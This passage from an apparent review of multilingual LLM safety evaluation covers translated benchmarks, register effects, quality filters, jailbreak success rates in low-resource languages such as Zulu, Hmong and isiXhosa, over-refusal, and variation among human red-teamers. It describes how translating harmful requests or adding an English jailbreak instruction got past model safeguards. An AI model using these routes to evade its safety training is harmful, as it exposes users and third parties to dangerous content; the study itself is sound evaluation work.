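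Human correction can repair these faults. For XSafety, professionals proofread the machine translations twice, and over 99% of a 10% sample passed inspection, according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. But a correct sentence may still be something no local person would write.

The last step is cultural rewriting. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) changed names such as DeShawn to Slamet, the social security number to the NIK (its Indonesian counterpart), and pounds to kilograms. Without such changes, English names produce mixed-language prompts. This problem also arose in the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), a joint test by the government institutes of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

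Rewriting can also change what a prompt tests. Azmi and colleagues replaced "Africans" with "Papuans" in some prompts. Models have probably had far more safety training on prejudice against Africans, so a model might fail the Indonesian version because of the group it names rather than the language. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) required translators to keep the original nationality or ethnicity in prompts about regional bias. That keeps the prompts comparable, but a Bengali prompt may then test a prejudice that matters little in Bangladesh.

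Translation also cannot add harms that are missing from the English set. Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, searched 80,587 prompts in twelve English safety datasets for 20 terms tied to crime in Bangladesh, such as *yaba* (methamphetamine pills) and *hundi* (an informal money-transfer network). The only one they found was "dowry", which appeared once. "Methamphetamine" appeared 290 times, so the datasets cover the general offence, but a translated prompt would probably not use the words people in Bangladesh use for it.

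### How often translations contain errors

Ning and colleagues measured error rates before and after correction. Their test set has 45,000 items in 12 languages, some from native sources and some adapted from English. For the adapted items, Google Translate or a language model produces a first version. A language model then lists the errors, grades each as critical, major or minor, and scores from 0 to 1 how well the text would work as a safety test. If the score is too low, a language model rewrites the text. Human annotators review and correct the results.

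In a random sample of 500 items, plain translation by a language model had an error rate of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay. The full procedure reduced these rates to 12% and 3%. This narrowed the gap from 35 percentage points to 9, but the Bengali error rate went from twice the Malay rate to four times it. Ning and colleagues class both languages as low-resource by their share of Common Crawl, so that label alone is a poor guide to translation error rates.

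These errors range from mistranslations to awkward style and wrong date formats. Ning and colleagues do not report how many were serious, so it is unclear how many would affect a safety score. Al Sahili and colleagues had a language model check their translations, and it rated 99.6% as preserving the relevant meaning. Their translator was newer, and a model may overlook errors that a native speaker would notice, but the two results probably differ mainly because an awkward translation can still convey the request.

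Ning and colleagues also told translators that they could make a prompt more harmful but never less. This guards against softened prompts, but any drift will be towards greater harmfulness. If a Bengali prompt is more openly harmful than its English source, a model may recognise and refuse it more easily, and so look safer in Bengali than it is.

### Formal and everyday speech

Translators also choose a register, the style of language that suits a situation. Azmi and colleagues tested how much this matters with 500 prompts in formal Indonesian. GPT-4o produced colloquial versions, Google Translate produced Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau ones, and native speakers corrected them all. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies for the six models that they tested in at least one regional language:

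| Model | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 | – |
| Sailor2 | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 | – |
| SeaLLMs v3 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 14.0 | – | – |
| SahabatAI | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 | – |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 19.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 9.6 |

The rate was higher in a regional language than in formal Indonesian in 11 of 13 comparisons, and in several it roughly doubled. Colloquial speech had a much smaller effect, raising the average rate across all ten models from 13.9% to 15.1%. Mustafa and Wu cite this study as showing "substantially higher" rates in both colloquial and regional speech, but that is true only of some models, and mainly in the regional languages.

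Colloquial speech also moved the models' rates in opposite directions, raising SahabatAI's by 6.2 points and lowering Sailor2's by 7.4. Azmi and colleagues report how far unsafe replies overlapped between the varieties, and McNemar's test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.1% or lower for both models. A translator's choice of style can therefore raise or lower a score by several points, depending on the model.

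Islam and colleagues found a larger effect in Bengali, in the opposite direction to the Indonesian average. Across 18 models, 63.3% of replies to formal prompts were at least partly unsafe, compared with 45.8% for colloquial ones. But their formal prompts read like newspaper investigations and their colloquial ones like personal pleas for help, so the task changes along with the register. They inspected 200 unsafe or partly unsafe replies to formal prompts, and 194 used the newspaper format. The gap is good evidence that a prompt's framing matters, but weaker evidence about the effect of formal language itself.

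Unnatural wording may itself affect the results. *Minionese* tests "translationese", the stilted style typical of translated text, separately from standard translation. Each type of prompt produced a different pattern of failures.

### What a quality filter does to the sample

One response to poor translations is to discard them, as Marx and Dunaiski (2026) did in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, a Stellenbosch University study of seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They tested the models in English and four African languages: Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. Each of the four makes up less than 0.01% of Common Crawl, far below the study's 0.1% cut-off for a low-resource language. The single-turn prompts came from MultiJail, and the multi-turn prompts came from 537 conversations in which people had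 jailbroken a model.

Marx and Dunaiski used Google Translate to translate every prompt and then translate it back into English, and scored the result against the original on three measures. BLEU counts matching word sequences, METEOR also counts synonyms and related word forms, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare meaning. They kept a prompt only if it scored more than one standard deviation above its language's average on all three. This left 47 single-turn prompts and 55 conversations.

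The filter addressed the translation problem but left a small sample. Cutting 315 prompts to 47 makes a confidence interval about 2.6 times as wide (the square root of 315/47). At a failure rate of 10%, the margin of error grows from 3.3 percentage points to 8.6. For the conversations, the interval becomes about 3.1 times as wide.

The filter also applied different standards to different languages. Each cut-off depends on the language's own average, so the filter discards most prompts even if the translations are good and keeps some even if they are all bad. Afrikaans conversations had an average BLEU score of 0.67, while the cut-offs for the other three languages were 0.60 to 0.64. An isiXhosa conversation could therefore count as high quality with a lower score than the average Afrikaans one.

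The prompts that pass the filter are probably unusual too, because short, plain sentences tend to survive translation into the target language and back best. These may also be the requests that a model most easily recognises as harmful, in which case the filter would make models look safer. Testing every prompt and reporting the results by translation quality would have kept the full sample and shown whether this happened.

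Marx and Dunaiski also report that translation quality correlated strongly with attack success in the conversations (0.87 for BERTScore, 0.91 for METEOR and 0.92 for BLEU). They conclude that attacks succeeded less often in isiXhosa and isiZulu probably because the translations were poor, not because the safeguards were stronger.

The paper does not state how many data points the correlation is based on. It was more likely calculated from averages than from individual conversations, because the attack in each conversation either succeeded or failed, and a roughly bell-shaped quality score cannot correlate with a yes-or-no outcome much above 0.8. The only average quality scores in the paper are for the four languages. Correlating those with the average attack success in each language gives 0.87 to 0.94, close to the published figures but not identical.

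If there are only four points, the evidence is weak. With four points and no true relationship, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so the p-value is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation. That gives 8% for BLEU and 13% for BERTScore, and neither is significant at the usual 5% level.

Even with more languages, it would be hard to separate the effects of poor machine translation from those of the tested model's poor understanding, because the two usually occur in the same languages. Either could explain the lower success rates and why isiXhosa and isiZulu produced more gibberish and unrelated replies. Human red-teamers got more harmful replies than the automated prompts in both languages, but the same happened in English, where there was nothing to translate.

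### Noise or systematic error

Translation can cause both kinds of error. Averaging over several independent translations would reduce the error from one translator's habits, but not the error from a loss of meaning that affects most translations into a language.

Suppose a share g of the prompts become so garbled that the model cannot give a harmful answer, and the rest work normally. Then

measured rate = (1 − g) × true rate

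Suppose a model's true rate of unsafe responses is 20%, and garbled prompts never produce one. If 12% of the prompts are garbled, the measured rate is 17.6%. With 315 prompts, sampling noise is about ±4.4 points, so nobody would notice the 2.4-point drop. If half the prompts are garbled, the measured rate is 10%, and the model looks twice as safe as it is. If translation is worse in low-resource languages, this error hides part of any real safety gap between them and English.

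A clumsy translation may also cause error in the opposite direction, by losing the words that would trigger a refusal while keeping enough meaning for the model to answer. Marx and Dunaiski's single-turn results fit loss of meaning better than this explanation. The language of the prompt clearly affected how many replies were irrelevant or nonsensical, but its effect on how many were harmful was not statistically significant. With 47 prompts, though, they could easily have missed a moderate effect on harm.

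In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) made a rough check of the noise by translating 75 harmful prompts into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog and testing a small Llama model on them. The model gave unsafe replies to between 7% and 11% of the prompts, depending on the language. Keeping only prompts on which two translators broadly agreed changed these rates by at most 2.4 percentage points, which is less than the sampling noise of about ±6.5 points from 75 prompts. But both translators may make the same mistakes if they learned from the same scarce text, so their agreement is only weak evidence against systematic error.

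Gaikwad nevertheless treats the rates as a lower bound, because guard models perform much worse on prompts that people have fully adapted to African languages. But a guard model's trouble classifying such prompts does not show that a chatbot would answer more of them. Gaikwad also accepts that the test cannot separate translation faults from mistakes by the judge, and either could have raised the rates.

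### Native prompts or parallel ones

Prompts written by native speakers avoid these problems. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), AraSafe has 12,141 Arabic prompts that people typed freely into a web interface, and 1,254 of them are harmful. That is about four times as many as MultiJail has in any one language. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that native speakers wrote about 5,800 harmful prompts for training an Arabic model, to cover requests that translation would not produce.

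Mustafa and Wu also give *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) as an example of native data. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) describes it as a collection of posts from the social network X, labelled hate, abusive or neutral. These posts can test a hate-speech detector, but not whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request.

Text originally written in a language does not always make a good test either. Ning and colleagues cite PolygloToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text in 17 languages, as finding that native text is often more toxic than translated text. Azmi and colleagues found that its Indonesian part was mostly news about deaths and accidents. AraSafe's writers came from eight countries, but Mustafa and Wu note that about two-thirds were from Egypt.

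Prompt writers can also introduce noise. One person wrote all 309 native prompts in the Bengali benchmark by Islam and colleagues, so another writer's style might have given a different score. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the other 570 prompts, and native speakers reviewed them line by line. Models gave unsafe or partly unsafe replies to 47.6% of the native prompts and 56.9% of the generated ones, though the two sets may also differ in content. Two native speakers judged whether 143 of the generated prompts were culturally authentic and agreed on only 52% of them, mainly because they judged English words in Bengali text differently.

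The larger drawback, as with *BabelSafe*, is that two scores may differ only because one set has harder prompts. Mustafa and Wu report an extreme case within a single language. The attack success rate against ChatGPT was 53% on FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark with adversarial prompts about local values, but 1.6% and 3.1% on two simpler Chinese benchmarks. If prompt design alone can produce a 50-point gap, a smaller gap between a native Arabic set and an English one is weak evidence that the language caused it.

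Mustafa and Wu also conclude that native benchmarks consistently reveal weaknesses that translated ones miss, citing *LinguaSafe* and *IndoSafety*. The claim is plausible, but these studies do not establish it, because both mix native and translated material and neither compares native and translated versions of the same requests.

Native prompts are better for estimating safety in one language, while parallel prompts checked by native speakers are better for comparing languages. Some teams combine the two by translating local material. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a Singaporean test set from real unsafe web content and produced versions in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, with human checks on the translations. Azmi and colleagues included prompts about Indonesian religion, history and politics among the 500 they translated into regional languages. These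 local prompts are parallel across languages, but they have no natural English equivalent to serve as a baseline. Akinode and colleagues kept that baseline by both directly translating and culturally adapting the same 100 English requests. Comparing the two versions within one language shows how much the adaptation changes the score.

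## Measured jailbreak rates across languages

Most published comparisons of safety between languages use directly translated prompts. The best-known results come from two 2023 studies of OpenAI models, which both found more harmful replies in languages with less training data. Later tests are harder to interpret because the models have changed and because a model can look safe in a language when it is only unable to answer.

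### The 2023 results

In the pilot by Deng and colleagues, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate was 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. In their full test, the averages were 4% and 15%. Among the low-resource languages in the full test, the rate was 28% in Bengali but only 8% in Swahili and 9% in Javanese. The Swahili rate was the same as the rate in Vietnamese, a high-resource language. Without Bengali, the low-resource average would be 8%, below the medium-resource average of 11%.

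GPT-4's results are more regular. Its unsafe rates ranged from 6% to 13% in the three low-resource languages and from 3% to 5% in the six others. If resource level had no effect, these three languages would have the three highest rates of the nine only about once in 84 times.

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tested the same version of GPT-4 in languages with even less data. They used Google Translate to translate 520 AdvBench prompts into 12 languages and the replies back into English. People then labelled each reply as harmful, refused or unclear. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 1% of the prompts in English, 16% in Guaraní, 29% in Hmong, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu.

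The paper's headline figure of 79% is the share of prompts that drew a harmful reply in at least one of those four low-resource languages. Comparing it with the 1% figure for English exaggerates the gap, because the attacker gets four attempts per prompt in the first case and only one in the second. The gap between low-resource and high-resource languages is still large on either measure. With a single attempt, the success rate averages 35% across the four low-resource languages and 3% across the four high-resource ones. With one attempt in each of the four languages, the rates are 79% and 11%.

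The two studies overlap in six languages, which makes them an accidental replication. Deng and colleagues used their own MultiJail prompts, human translators and GPT-4 as the judge, while Yong and colleagues used AdvBench, machine translation and human labels. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies from GPT-4:

| Language | MultiJail | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Italian | 2.5 | 0.6 |
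| Chinese | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Arabic | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Thai | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| Bengali | 12.7 | 13.3 |

The two studies' Thai rates differ by 5 points, which the random choice of prompts would rarely produce (the p-value is about 0.7%). The other rates differ by 2 points or less, so one study's translators or judge probably did not create the gap between English and Bengali. But both studies used Google Translate on the replies, so an error at that step could have affected both.

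### Adding a jailbreak instruction

Deng and colleagues also combined each translated prompt with a well-known jailbreak instruction in English. ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose to 72% in English and to an average of 81% in the other nine languages. Among those nine, the rate varied little with the amount of training data, averaging 82% in high-resource languages, 81% in medium-resource ones and 79% in low-resource ones. GPT-4's rate was 28% in English, 40% in high-resource languages, 37% in medium-resource ones and 45% in low-resource ones. The researchers suggest that the jailbreak instruction largely determines the model's response, so the language of the request has little influence.

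Their finding that harmful replies are about three times as likely in low-resource languages therefore applies only to plain requests. It could not hold for ChatGPT with the jailbreak, because the rate in English is already 72%, and three times that would exceed 100%. Tests with high failure rates generally show smaller ratios between languages. Mustafa and Wu cite S-Eval, a safety benchmark on which scores fall from 55.85% in Chinese to 46.15% in Swahili. If the score is the share of safe replies, failures rise from 44% to 54%, an increase of just over a fifth.

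Translating the jailbreak instruction as well reduced ChatGPT's average unsafe rate from 81% to 59%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT did not understand the translated instruction well enough to follow it. If so, ChatGPT's weaker grasp of these languages made it look safer.

Results can also vary a lot within English. With the same jailbreak instruction added to English requests, the same version of GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 28% of the MultiJail prompts and 56% of the AdvBench prompts that Yong and colleagues used. Neither test involved translation, so the difference must come mainly from the prompts, the labelling or the way the researchers set up the attack. This 28-point difference is larger than the gap between English and any of the nine other languages in the MultiJail test of GPT-4 with the jailbreak.

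### Newer models

Plain translated requests seldom drew harmful replies from the seven commercial models that Marx and Dunaiski tested. On the 47 single-turn prompts that passed their translation filter, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time in any language, with rates of 13.0% in Kiswahili and 17.4% in isiZulu. These rates are consistent with 6 and 8 harmful replies out of 46. The 95% Wilson interval for isiZulu runs from about 9% to 31%, so DeepSeek's true rate could be close to the other models' rates or three times as high.

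The language of the prompt had a statistically significant effect on the type of reply (p < 0.001) but not on whether it was harmful (p = 0.089). Marx and Dunaiski conclude that language does not determine whether a reply is harmful. That is too strong, because English had the lowest harmful rate for all seven models, and the test compared only the five pooled rates, so it did not account for this consistency. The seven results are not independent, because every model received the same prompts, but they fit a small gap that 47 prompts were too few to confirm.

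In 2023, ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 7.9% of plain Swahili requests, which is similar to the rates for the newer models. The study reports a steep fall since then because its 2023 figure for Swahili, 83%, comes from the test with the added jailbreak instruction.

The Zulu results are better evidence of improvement. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 53% of Zulu prompts in 2023, while GPT-4o, a later model, did so for at most 10% in Marx and Dunaiski's tests. The two studies used different prompts, and the translation filter may have favoured requests that models easily recognise as harmful. These differences probably do not explain a drop of more than 40 points, especially since the two prompt sets gave similar rates for GPT-4 in most of the languages they shared.

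Multi-turn conversations succeeded far more often, and here English had the highest average rate. These are the average harmful rates over the seven models, with machine-translated conversations:

| English | Afrikaans | Kiswahili | isiZulu | isiXhosa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 69% | 62% | 49% | 46% |

These models had lower measured jailbreak rates in isiXhosa than in English, but it is doubtful that they are safer in isiXhosa, because Marx and Dunaiski found extra gibberish in isiXhosa and isiZulu.

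The choice of conversations also inflates the English jailbreak rate relative to other languages, because all of them came from a collection of jailbreaks that had already succeeded in English. Many were likely to fail under any new conditions, and 27% did fail in English when the researchers replayed them against these seven models. Changing the language adds another possible reason for failure, even if the translation is perfect. The test can show that these jailbreaks often still work after translation, but it is a poor way to compare safeguards between English and isiXhosa.

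### Replies that are neither harmful nor refusals

A clear refusal in English and a string of gibberish in isiXhosa both count as "not harmful", although only the refusal reflects safety training. If a usable reply is one that either answers or refuses the request, then

measured rate = usable share of replies × harmful share of usable replies

A model with less training data in a language may refuse harmful requests less reliably, which raises the measured jailbreak rate. But it may also produce fewer usable replies, which lowers the rate, so the net effect can go either way.

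The results that Yong and colleagues published for GPT-4 show how much this matters. Their "unclear" replies include nonsense, but also cases where GPT-4 merely identified the language, translated the request into English or misunderstood it. In one example it took a request for a computer script to be about a theatre script. The last column leaves the unclear replies out:

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful, without unclear replies |
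|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% | 14% |
| Guaraní | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |

If testers count unclear replies as safe, GPT-4's jailbreak rate is much lower in Hmong (29%) than in Zulu (53%). If they drop those replies, the rate is higher in Hmong (86% against 76%), and the rate in Guaraní goes from far below that in Scots Gaelic to almost the same. Reporting the three types of reply separately avoids this problem. It shows, for example, that GPT-4 refused only 5% of the Hmong requests and gave unclear replies to two-thirds of them.

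The 29% rate, which keeps unclear replies in the total, is the better estimate of how often a request in Hmong leads to a harmful answer. The 174 usable replies are more informative about whether GPT-4's safety training works in Hmong, and only 24 of them were refusals. But the usable replies make up only a third of the original sample, and the requests that GPT-4 understood may be unusually simple.

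Deng and colleagues tested three smaller open models as well as ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table compares GPT-4 with those three: Vicuna, SeaLLM-v2 (built for Southeast Asian languages) and Llama 2. It shows how their unsafe rates change when invalid replies are left out:

| Model | Invalid replies | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | counted as safe | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
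| | left out | 3.6% | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| SeaLLM-v2 | counted as safe | 4.9% | 12.0% | 20.9% |
| | left out | 5.0% | 12.9% | 38.1% |
| Vicuna | counted as safe | 40.3% | 42.8% | 28.8% |
| | left out | 44.0% | 56.9% | 75.3% |
| Llama 2 | counted as safe | 2.2% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| | left out | 2.4% | 6.4% | 2.5% |

The reversal seen earlier for Vicuna in Bengali holds for low-resource languages as a group. In the formula, the share of Vicuna's replies that were usable fell from 92% in high-resource languages to 38% in low-resource ones, which outweighed the rise in the harmful share of usable replies from 44% to 75%. Whether invalid replies are counted hardly matters for GPT-4, which gave few of them in these languages.

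Llama 2 is an exception. A third of its replies in low-resource languages were invalid, but only 2.5% of the valid ones were unsafe, so poor language skills do not always hide a high rate of unsafe replies. Llama 2 also tended to reply in English whatever the language of the prompt, which may have helped its English safety training carry over.

A similar pattern appears in newer small models built for devices such as phones. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models with up to 5 billion parameters and translated their 70 harmful questions into Chinese, Italian, Arabic, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. Some models that officially support many languages, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2, had relatively high attack success rates in the medium-resource languages, Arabic and Korean. Many of the other models officially support only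 English, and these generally had higher rates in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones, the opposite of the gap in GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues attribute the low rates in languages such as Swahili to a "capability deficit", meaning that the models cannot write coherent text in the language, so the attack fails without any refusal. They believe the English-only models picked up some Chinese and Italian by accident during training, enough to understand a harmful request and answer it. This hypothesis fits Vicuna's results. The study's judge labels every reply either safe or unsafe, with no category for invalid replies, so a low success rate could reflect either incompetence or refusal.

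The problem also affects comparisons between versions of a model. Suppose a new version of a small model learns to write proper Swahili but receives no extra safety training in it. Some replies that used to be gibberish will become harmful answers, so the measured jailbreak rate will rise even though the model refuses just as often. A developer could mistake this for a failure of safety training.

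Larger models still give invalid replies. The joint test by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science found more gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, although acceptability rates in every language were within about 10–15% of the English rate. In *TukaBench*, Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, deflected 57% of one set of isiXhosa prompts, so its isiXhosa score depends heavily on how testers count deflections.

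### Over-refusal and current models

A model can also look safe in a language because it refuses too much. Suppose it refuses 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones in English, but 97% and 25% in another language. It would look safer in the second language on a test with only harmful prompts, even though it is worse there at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Mustafa and Wu therefore recommend that benchmarks measure wrongful refusals as well as harmful replies.

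Some developers do measure both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers 16 types of harm in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. By the Common Crawl cut-offs that Deng and colleagues use, none of these is a low-resource language. The main tables pool all seven languages:

| Fable 5.1 | Harmless replies to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
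|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 94.67% (±0.73) | 0% |
| On claude.ai | 99.53% (±0.08) | 0.34% (±0.06) |

A pooled figure can hide poor performance in one language. If the seven languages have equal numbers of prompts, six languages at 96.3% and one at 85% would also average about 94.67%. The ±0.73-point margin would not show this, because it measures uncertainty in the average, not the spread between languages.

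Pooled figures still limit how high the failure rate can be in any one language. If each language had the same number of prompts, its failure rate can be at most seven times the pooled rate, which would happen if all the failures were in that language. Without a system prompt, that limit is 37%, too high to be useful. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, it is 3.3% for harmful replies and 2.4% for wrongful refusals. A pooled refusal rate of 0% means that Fable 5.1 made no wrongful refusals in any of the seven languages. So if the grading is accurate, Fable 5.1 has at most small gaps between languages on claude.ai for single requests of this kind.

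Results were similar for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its harmless-reply rate was 97.84%, with minimal differences across the same seven languages, according to Section 8 of an online summary of the model's card. OpenAI also tests GPT-5 for disallowed content in multiple languages, using language models to grade the replies.

*TukaBench* provides better evidence on current models in low-resource languages. GPT-5.2 stayed close to its English rate in most of the African languages, but Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on more than half of the Yoruba prompts. Good results in languages such as Hindi and Korean therefore do not guarantee good results in languages with much less data, and models released around the same time can differ widely in Yoruba.

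### How much of the gap is real

The gap for GPT-4 in 2023 was almost certainly real. Even counting every unclear reply in Zulu as safe gives a harmful rate of 53%, compared with 1% in English. Counting them all as harmful gives 83%.

Judge error is also an unlikely explanation. Deng and colleagues measured a rate of 12.7% for GPT-4 in Bengali. Suppose the true rate was only 1%, as in English, and the judge caught 90% of harmful replies. The judge would then have had to flag about 12% of the harmless Bengali replies to produce the measured rate, although it flagged at most 1% of the harmless English ones. Poor machine translation could make a judge less accurate, but it is hard to see why it would make the judge flag so many refusals as harmful. For judge error to be the explanation, the human labellers who worked with Yong and colleagues would also have had to make about as many mistakes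 on a different set of prompts.

The evidence that some models are safer in low-resource languages is much weaker. It comes mainly from small models that struggle to write the language and from machine-translated conversations that often produced gibberish. Both lower the measured jailbreak rate without making the model safer. Because garbled prompts and invalid replies are more common in low-resource languages, many published figures probably understate the real gap, unless the judge wrongly flags enough harmless replies as harmful to offset this.

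For current models, the size of the gap depends on the model and the language. It appears small for Claude Fable 5.1 on claude.ai in seven languages with plenty of data, and for GPT-5.2 in most of the African languages in *TukaBench*. It is large for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Yoruba. Quoting a general figure, such as "three times as likely", extends a 2023 result for two OpenAI models to systems that behave very differently.

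Even a large, real gap between languages does not show that safety scores are noisier in low-resource languages. If Claude Haiku 4.5 scored close to 58% in Yoruba and 2% in English every time testers wrote new prompts and hired new translators, both scores would be reliable. A model could also have the same true jailbreak rate in both languages but Yoruba scores that range from 5% to 25% depending on the translator.

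A higher failure rate brings more sampling noise. Measuring a rate of 58% as precisely as a rate of 2% takes about 12 times as many prompts. But the same would be true of two models tested in English with those failure rates.

Finding out whether a language adds its own noise requires repeated tests in that language and in English. The two 2023 tests of GPT-4 are only a rough example because they used different prompts, translators and judges. Their results differed by 0.6 points in Bengali, the only low-resource language they shared, and by 5.3 points in Thai, which has more data. With 315 and 520 prompts, chance alone could easily have produced a 4-point difference in Bengali, so the close match may be partly luck.

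## Variation between red-teamers, attempts and test runs

A repeated safety test can give a different result because another person does the red teaming, the attacker gets more attempts, the software has different settings, or the model answers differently even when nothing else has changed.

Attempts and runs are easy to confuse. If testers make ten attempts at each request and count it as a success when any of them works, the score goes up. A run is one pass through the whole test, so ten runs give ten scores. The average should stay about the same however many runs there are, and the spread shows how noisy a single run is.

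### Three testers per language

Marx and Dunaiski followed their automated tests with human red teaming by native speakers. Each tester corrected a machine-translated opening prompt, sent it to GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok in turn, and continued each conversation for up to ten inputs. Kiswahili had one tester, who succeeded in 63.3% of conversations. The other languages had three testers each:

| Language | Lowest | Middle (inferred) | Highest | Spread |
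|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.5% | 90.9% | 93.8% | 14.3 points |
| Afrikaans | 86.7% | 90.5% | 91.0% | 4.4 points |
| isiXhosa | 36.7% | 63.3% | 74.1% | 37.4 points |
| isiZulu | 29.2% | 77.3% | 78.8% | 49.6 points |

The paper gives only the lowest and highest of the three testers' rates. The middle rates can be calculated from the published averages if those are simple means of all three.

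Some spread would occur by chance even if all the testers were equally good. The paper does not give each tester's counts, but the isiXhosa percentages fit 11 successes in 30 conversations, 19 in 30 and 20 in 27. If these counts are right, three equally good testers would differ this much only about 1.2% of the time. The probability is below 0.1% for isiZulu, where the lowest and highest percentages fit 7 of 24 and 26 of 33, and about 10% for English. The Afrikaans spread is no larger than chance would normally produce.

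These p-values are somewhat too low because each tester pursued the same goals with three models, so the conversations are not independent. If outcomes for the same goal had a correlation of 0.3, the isiXhosa p-value would rise to about 6%, while the isiZulu one would stay below 1%. Sampling error could therefore explain the isiXhosa spread, but probably not the isiZulu one.

However, the isiZulu spread comes from one tester. The other two were within about 1.5 points of each other. Without that tester, isiZulu would have looked as consistent as Afrikaans, and its average would have been 78% instead of 62%.

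### Percentage points or odds

Success rates in English and Afrikaans were close to 100%, which left little room for testers to differ. One way to allow for this is to compare odds, the number of successes per failure. The best English tester had 15 successes per failure and the worst had 3.9. In isiXhosa the figures were 2.9 and 0.58. The ratio between best and worst is 3.9 in English and 4.9 in isiXhosa. These ratios are much closer than the gaps in success rate between best and worst, which were 14 percentage points in English and 37 in isiXhosa.

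In log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), the spread between testers is about 1.4 in English, 0.4 in Afrikaans, 1.6 in isiXhosa and 2.2 in isiZulu. Each figure has a margin of error of more than 1, so the data cannot show that testers differ more in isiXhosa than in English.

Percentage points show how far a published score might move if someone else did the testing, and by that measure the isiXhosa and isiZulu scores are much less reliable than the English one. Log-odds are better for finding out whether the language makes testers differ more in skill, and the evidence that it does is weak. Much of the extra noise in isiXhosa may arise only because its success rate is nearer 50%, where sampling noise is also greater.

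The Afrikaans results are also evidence against a simple link between resource level and variation among testers. Afrikaans is a low-resource language by the study's cut-off, yet its testers were the most consistent, even on the log-odds scale.

The testers also graded their own conversations, and ended each one when they considered a reply harmful. A strict tester and an unskilled one would both record few successes, so the spread reflects differences in both grading and skill. Having every tester in a language grade the same set of conversations would separate the two.

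The choice of tester can even remove the gap between languages. In the paper's breakdown of human results by model, three rows each appear to come from a single tester. The English row adds up to 31 successes in 39 conversations, which matches the English tester with the lowest success rate. The isiXhosa and isiZulu rows match the testers with the highest success rates in those languages. The rates in these rows are 79% in English, 74% in isiXhosa and 79% in isiZulu, while the averages over all testers are 88%, 58% and 62%.

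### What the gain from human testers shows

Human testers succeeded more often than the automated conversations in every language:

| Language | Automated | Human | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 points |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 points |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 points |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 points |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 points |

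Marx and Dunaiski think the gains in isiXhosa and isiZulu confirm that poor translation caused the low automated rates. But English, which needed no translation, gained 15 points. The most obvious explanation is that people can adapt to a model's replies, while the automated test sent a fixed list of prompts. The largest gain was in Afrikaans, where the machine translations had scored best. Measured in log-odds, the gain in English is about twice the gain in isiXhosa.

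Better translation may still have helped. The models write isiXhosa badly, so adapting a conversation might work less well in that language, and translation could then have added a gain of its own. A cleaner test would send the corrected translations automatically, without letting anyone adapt them.

Two other differences complicate the comparison. The automated rates average over seven models, but the human testers used only three of them. Those three exclude the most resistant model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but also the two most vulnerable ones, so it is unclear whether this raises or lowers the gain. The researchers also classified the automated replies from English back-translations, while the testers read replies in the original language. Any harm lost in back-translation would lower only the automated rate.

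Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives the average human success rate as 75.8% in the results and 77.1% in the conclusion. The gains in isiXhosa and isiZulu are 12.3 and 12.7 points in the results but 28.6% and 30.6% in the conclusion. The conclusion's figures are close to the gains of the best tester in each language. The headline rise from 59.8% to 75.8% also seems to compare two kinds of average. The first figure is the plain average of the five languages. The same average for humans would be 72.1%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16.

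Even 12 points is small compared with the uncertainty from having only three isiXhosa testers. If they were a random sample of possible testers, the 95% interval for the average success rate would extend about 48 points on either side of 58%.

### Exercises with more testers

Three testers per language are also too few to compare how much testers vary in each language. In a standard test, the difference between two languages would be significant only if the standard deviation between testers were about six times as large in one as in the other. With ten testers per language, a factor of two would be enough.

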